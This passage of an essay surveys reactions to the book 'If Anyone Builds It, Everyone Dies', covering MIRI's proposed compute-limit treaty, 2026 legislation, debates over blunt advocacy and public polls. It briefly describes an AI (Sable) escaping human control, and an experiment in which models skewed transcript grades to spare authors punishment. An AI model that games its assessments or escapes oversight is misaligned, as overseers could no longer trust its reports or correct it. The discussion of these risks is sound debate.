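The draft treaty that accompanies the book is somewhat looser than the book, since it limits unmonitored chips to the equivalent of 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip), twice the book's figure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and that individuals rarely own that many. Countries would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared facilities. A new international agency would inspect these facilities, and its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, subject to a vote within thirty days.

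In November 2025, members of MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller version of the proposed ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller ones freely.

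The upper limit would immediately rule out training models as large as some that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that two well-known open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times that amount of computation. People could go on using existing AI, but the version published with the book would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. This closes a loophole, since companies can make a finished model much more capable with comparatively little extra training.

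The limit on chips helps to enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at their full theoretical speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10^24 operations but only about a week to pass 10^22. An owner with a small, legal set of chips could therefore carry out a run that needs approval without telling anyone, and the authorities would have to catch this by other means, such as whistleblowers.

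The two versions also differ over who would be in charge. The version published with the book has a council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Scher and colleagues start with only the United States and China, which they consider indispensable, and let others join later. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, which supports Mowshowitz's view of unilateral pauses. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

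Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI and America's technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. Collier reports in Asterisk that mainstream AI safety organisations see the book's version as unworkable and ruinous to the world economy. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, so they include a staged plan that builds up to the full agreement. They thought their limits would be sufficient in late 2025 but warned that progress in AI could make them less effective if the agreement is delayed.

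They also make an argument that assumes less risk than the book does. They write that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and MIRI's *Summary* calls catastrophe only "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence with present methods. Alexander could accept this premise, since his estimate is well above 10 percent, but to support the ban he would still have to believe that it reduces the danger more than his own programme does.

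### Political proposals in 2026

In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Reason, "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...", November 2026). The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Unless other countries took similar action, it would be the unilateral pause that Mowshowitz thinks would not help. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

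Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but wants legislation to slow the leading companies. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is close to Alexander's programme but adds a legal power to stop a dangerous project. MIRI's agreement, by contrast, could keep development halted for decades.

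## Whether MIRI was right to address the public so bluntly

Alexander and Mowshowitz both think the book is overconfident but want the public to read it anyway. Whether that makes sense depends on how blunt language affects the people who hear it, which MIRI and the incrementalists also disagree about.

### Two theories of publicity

MIRI offered Alexander "moral clarity" as the reason to fund it, and it also counts on that clarity to win over the public. In the opening of his review, Alexander says incrementalists believe a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with people in academia, industry and government, who prefer to deal with people who look and sound normal. He says MIRI believes the public is sick of cautious, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case clearly and without hedging.

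Alexander says that both sides sincerely hold their positions and don't want to adjust them for publicity. Yet each also thinks its own message is the better publicity. Both should be a little suspicious of themselves here, since people easily believe that what they already want to say is also what will work.

Both theories could still be right, because they describe different audiences. An official may need a calm adviser, while a voter may ignore anyone who sounds rehearsed. The two approaches conflict only if officials start to associate everyone who worries about AI with MIRI's most alarming statements.

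Yudkowsky and Soares give as a further reason for speaking plainly that a surprising number of elected officials have told them they see the danger but can't say so for fear of the repercussions. If many politicians privately agree and each thinks they are alone, a blunt book could help without changing anybody's mind, by making the subject safer to raise. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if everyone believed a sixteenth of what the two of them believe, there would be international treaties within the month. The fraction is rhetoric, and nobody can check what unnamed officials said in private, but readers don't have to share the authors' near-certainty to accept this argument.

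Alexander also has a personal reason to be cautious about predicting that one of Yudkowsky's projects will fail. About fifteen years before the review, Yudkowsky began a Harry Potter fan fiction meant to help AI safety, which eventually ran to 661,619 words (New Statesman, 2025). In a passage of the review preserved in Scene Wiki's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Alexander recalls gingerly suggesting that this was a poor use of time for almost the only person working full-time on the problem. He now thinks he was completely wrong, because hundreds of thousands of people read the story and he still meets MIT students who admit in private that it led them to work on AI safety. He values the labour it recruited at a few billion dollars.

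The estimate leaves out any readers whom the story drew to companies building AI. The fan fiction also needed to attract a fairly small number of gifted students, while the book needs to persuade enough voters and politicians to get a treaty. Alexander had seen drawbacks to the fan fiction as publicity, too, and once declined to fund a plan to give copies to students in Bangalore because an earlier attempt had made people angry about spending charity money on it.

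### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz thinks the book makes its case in simpler, more normal language than Yudkowsky's earlier writing. He calls it a message of hope because it tells people they can choose a different path. He expects it to persuade newcomers, though he isn't one himself.

Other readers who share the authors' worries disliked the writing. Shakeel Hashim agreed with the message but called the book "such a chore to read" in Transformer. In Mowshowitz's first collection of reactions, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, complained about the number of parables. Mowshowitz, who liked the style, replied that much of what looks like bad writing about AI guards against misreadings that nobody would imagine without having seen them. John Pressman thought the constant interruptions to prevent misreadings made the book harder to follow. But he cited Alexander's point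 about Yudkowsky's record and was content to let the public's reaction settle the matter.

Mowshowitz approves of people who openly demand a ban, even though he thinks MIRI's earlier warnings backfired. The difference is probably that the early warnings reached people who could found AI companies, which few readers of a popular book can do. By 2025 the companies were also racing each other openly, so a warning could do much less to advertise AI.

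Raemon makes a related argument in *The title is reasonable*, writing that Yudkowsky and Soares spent about eight years toning themselves down because people told them they were bad at public relations. From their point of view, the result was that OpenAI co-opted effective altruism, a charitable movement that supports much AI safety work, and started a dangerous race. This explains why they would no longer stay quiet, but it is weak evidence that speaking out works better, because by MIRI's own account its early warnings helped start the AI companies that it later failed to restrain by being quieter.

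Raemon wants someone to attempt "Overton smashing". The Overton window is the range of opinions that people can express in politics without seeming outlandish. Raemon thinks that moving it takes someone with real conviction, who will inevitably irritate many people, and that repeating a careful message slightly louder won't work. A demand for a total shutdown may also help moderates, who can distance themselves from Yudkowsky and then ask for serious international coordination.

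Mowshowitz agrees that a movement can benefit from having both kinds of advocate. He expects opponents to attribute the most extreme view to everyone, but thinks they would do that anyway. He also notes that demands far outside the Overton window have sometimes succeeded, with good results (the abolition of slavery) and bad ones (communism and fascism). These examples show that such demands can succeed, but they are weak evidence of how often they do, because people forget most of the extreme demands that failed.

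Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence is a separate problem. Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpreting AI systems at Google DeepMind, argued under Raemon's post that a risk above 98 percent is much harder to defend than one above 20 percent. The lower figure would already support many of the same conclusions, so Nanda thought the book gave thoughtful readers an unnecessary reason to reject it, though he still expected it to do more good than harm. Mowshowitz also calls 98 percent an extreme level of confidence, but he finds it much less absurd than 2 percent.

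In the book's online supplement, the authors explain that the title isn't meant to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save them. The comparison works for a title, but the book has room in its 256 pages for the weaker case as well. The authors couldn't honestly have put the risk at 20 percent, but they could have argued that a 20 percent risk was enough, as members of MIRI's technical governance team later did for 10 percent.

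### Collier's objection

Clara Collier, who is worried about superintelligence, makes the strongest case against welcoming the book for the attention it brings. In Asterisk, she argues that doubts like Alexander's and Mowshowitz's matter because slightly different accounts of how AI might take over lead to substantially different research and policies.

She thinks the proposed limit on chips follows from a very specific set of beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI that other systems can't monitor or counter, and that this AI could improve its own code so much that the amount of hardware it had would hardly matter. Someone who expects several AIs to improve gradually would have reason to study them, build defences and correct mistakes along the way. A reader persuaded by the book might therefore support the wrong policy, even if the general worry is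 justified.

Collier argues that the book barely defends these beliefs. It covers the idea of a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman ability in two sentences of its introduction, though she considers the idea essential to its case. She thinks that without such a jump, people would get more than one chance to align a superintelligence. She also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using evidence selectively. They cite Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that produced jealous, angry messages in 2023, as a sign of how strange AI minds are, but leave out that developers have since made such behaviour very rare. She recommends Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead, because they at least contain the real argument.

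Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Harms thinks a sudden jump is fairly likely but says the argument doesn't depend on one. The Sable story deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control, and the book says it could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs instead.

Harms also gives a different reason why there is only one chance. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and people had time for one attempt to deflect it, their experience with spacecraft would be useful, but a failure would still kill everyone. Researchers could likewise learn a great deal from weaker AIs but get no practice with a system that can take over the world, so on this reading present research is useful but insufficient.

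Collier replied in the comments that she understood the authors believed their case didn't need a sudden jump, but she disagreed. In the book's scenario, the AI Sable wakes up one night with a completely new ability and desire to escape. She also called their argument flawed because it argues that current techniques will necessarily fail, rather than that they might.

Harms is right that if a mistake can't be undone, researchers get only one chance, however gradually AI improves. But how likely they are to fail depends on how much they can learn from weaker systems. Collier's objection is therefore stronger against the book's certainty than against the claim, which Mowshowitz accepts, that building superintelligence soon would be reckless.

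It also counts less against the two reviewers than against anyone who promotes the book without comment. Both told their readers where they disagreed, and Alexander complained that the book didn't defend the sudden jump in the Sable story. Mowshowitz found her review very disappointing by Asterisk's usual standards and thought she was arguing against an imagined opponent. Alexander called it mostly negative, but in an October 2025 post extracted in Scene Wiki's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said that every review he had read contained something useful except the one in the New York Times. That review accused the book of not defining superintelligence, but the book defines it on page 4.

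### Whether sympathetic critics should hold back

Some of the book's supporters were exasperated by its most detailed critics, many of whom agreed that AI might kill everyone. The writer Aella compared these critics to scientists who respond to a warning about an approaching asteroid by complaining that it is 20 percent slower than the author says. She wanted reviewers to begin by saying that they were worried too and were glad someone was telling the public.

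Some readers on LessWrong went further and argued that anyone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 or 20 percent should raise the alarm almost as loudly as MIRI does. One worried that the public would hear only that these people disagreed with MIRI and assume there was little to fear. Others objected that someone who sees a 30 percent chance of a bad outcome doesn't want the same policies as someone who is 98 percent sure of extinction, and that pretending to agree would mislead the public in a different way.

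A few critics said different things to different audiences. One criticized details of the book on LessWrong while recommending it to acquaintances. Another, commenting under *The title is reasonable*, described arguing against excessive pessimism with people who already worry about AI, and against complacency with people who simply think AI is cool. This approach is sensible in private conversation, but it is less useful to someone like Alexander, whose readers include both groups, or to anyone whose posts journalists can read.

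It was also arguably unfair to ask critics to focus on what they shared with the authors, when the authors could have chosen a title that more of their allies accepted. Raemon conceded that the authors should at least have considered something like "If anyone builds it, everyone loses". One of the authors answered that they had never tried to speak for the whole movement and had simply described the situation as they saw it. He didn't want critics to keep quiet, but he asked those who believed the present race was reckless to say so clearly to a broad audience, so that nobody would mistake a technical disagreement for reassurance.

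Alexander and Mowshowitz already do roughly this. Their doubts also show hesitant readers, as unconditional praise could not, that a person can reject the authors' certainty and still take the danger seriously.

### Sales, readers and polls

One enthusiastic reader noted that the book was number seven on the New York Times best-seller list. The ranking compares that week's sales but doesn't show who bought the book, and some of the early buyers were already convinced. In July 2025, Alexander had told his readers that preorders were especially helpful to supporters of the cause because they create buzz and attract booksellers.

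The endorsements are better evidence about the incrementalists' fear that blunt language alienates respectable people. Alexander was surprised that they came from former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, security expert Bruce Schneier and several former national security officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, remained sceptical that AI would cause extinction but wrote that his scepticism might be a failure of imagination. So the title did not put off everyone in government circles. But publishers don't print refusals to endorse a book, so we can't tell how many people it did put off.

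Newspaper reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. Stephen Marche compared reading it to being stuck in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip, according to Kris Yotam's wiki article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cares about the future has a responsibility to read it.

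Besides the semi-outsider who picked up the book because of Alexander's review, a few other readers from outside MIRI's circle wrote about it. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* is by someone who wanted a simple, clear statement of Yudkowsky's case and mostly got it. A blogger called cipher reported in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2* that the early chapters had seemed simplistic but that the authors later changed cipher's mind. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, thought the book worth reading for people who had only heard others scoff at the idea.

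Others were disappointed. One sympathetic reader, who posted *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, had hoped for a clear explanation of why experts are so concerned and didn't find one. The environmental writer Jeremy Williams, who reviewed the book in November 2026, had not planned to read it and called its title hyperbolic.

The reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes argued that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want things, and later published evidence against that objection. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and 3 percent of the time when told that a positive grade would. The reviewer thought this might be an early sign of AI systems wanting things, so the experiment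 did more to answer the objection than the book's rhetoric had.

These accounts show that the book can persuade a newcomer, but not how often it does. People who write long reviews of a book about AI are unusual, and several of these reviewers already followed blogs where Yudkowsky's ideas are familiar.

Polls from late 2026 show that most ordinary Americans were worried about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reported in "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (November 2026). AP-NORC reported in "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (October 2026) that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast.

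The public had been wary of AI well before the book. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 69 percent of American voters wanted AI regulated as a dangerous and powerful technology, and a 2025 poll in which 60 percent of British voters supported laws against creating superintelligence. The polls asked different questions, so they can't measure how much opinion changed after September 2025.

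Any change also has several other possible causes. *AI 2027* had been publicizing a similar danger since earlier in 2025, and AI became far more capable over the following year. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, thinks the most likely cause for people who began to worry recently is Jacob Coxon's resignation letter. Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic with a public warning on 8 September 2026.

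The book may have made journalists and politicians more willing to listen to Coxon, or the letter may have had that effect on its own. Researchers could measure the book's effect on readers by giving it to a random half of a group of people new to the subject and asking everyone about AI before and afterwards. This experiment would not measure the effect Yudkowsky and Soares hope for most, which is that officials who already agree with them will start to say so.
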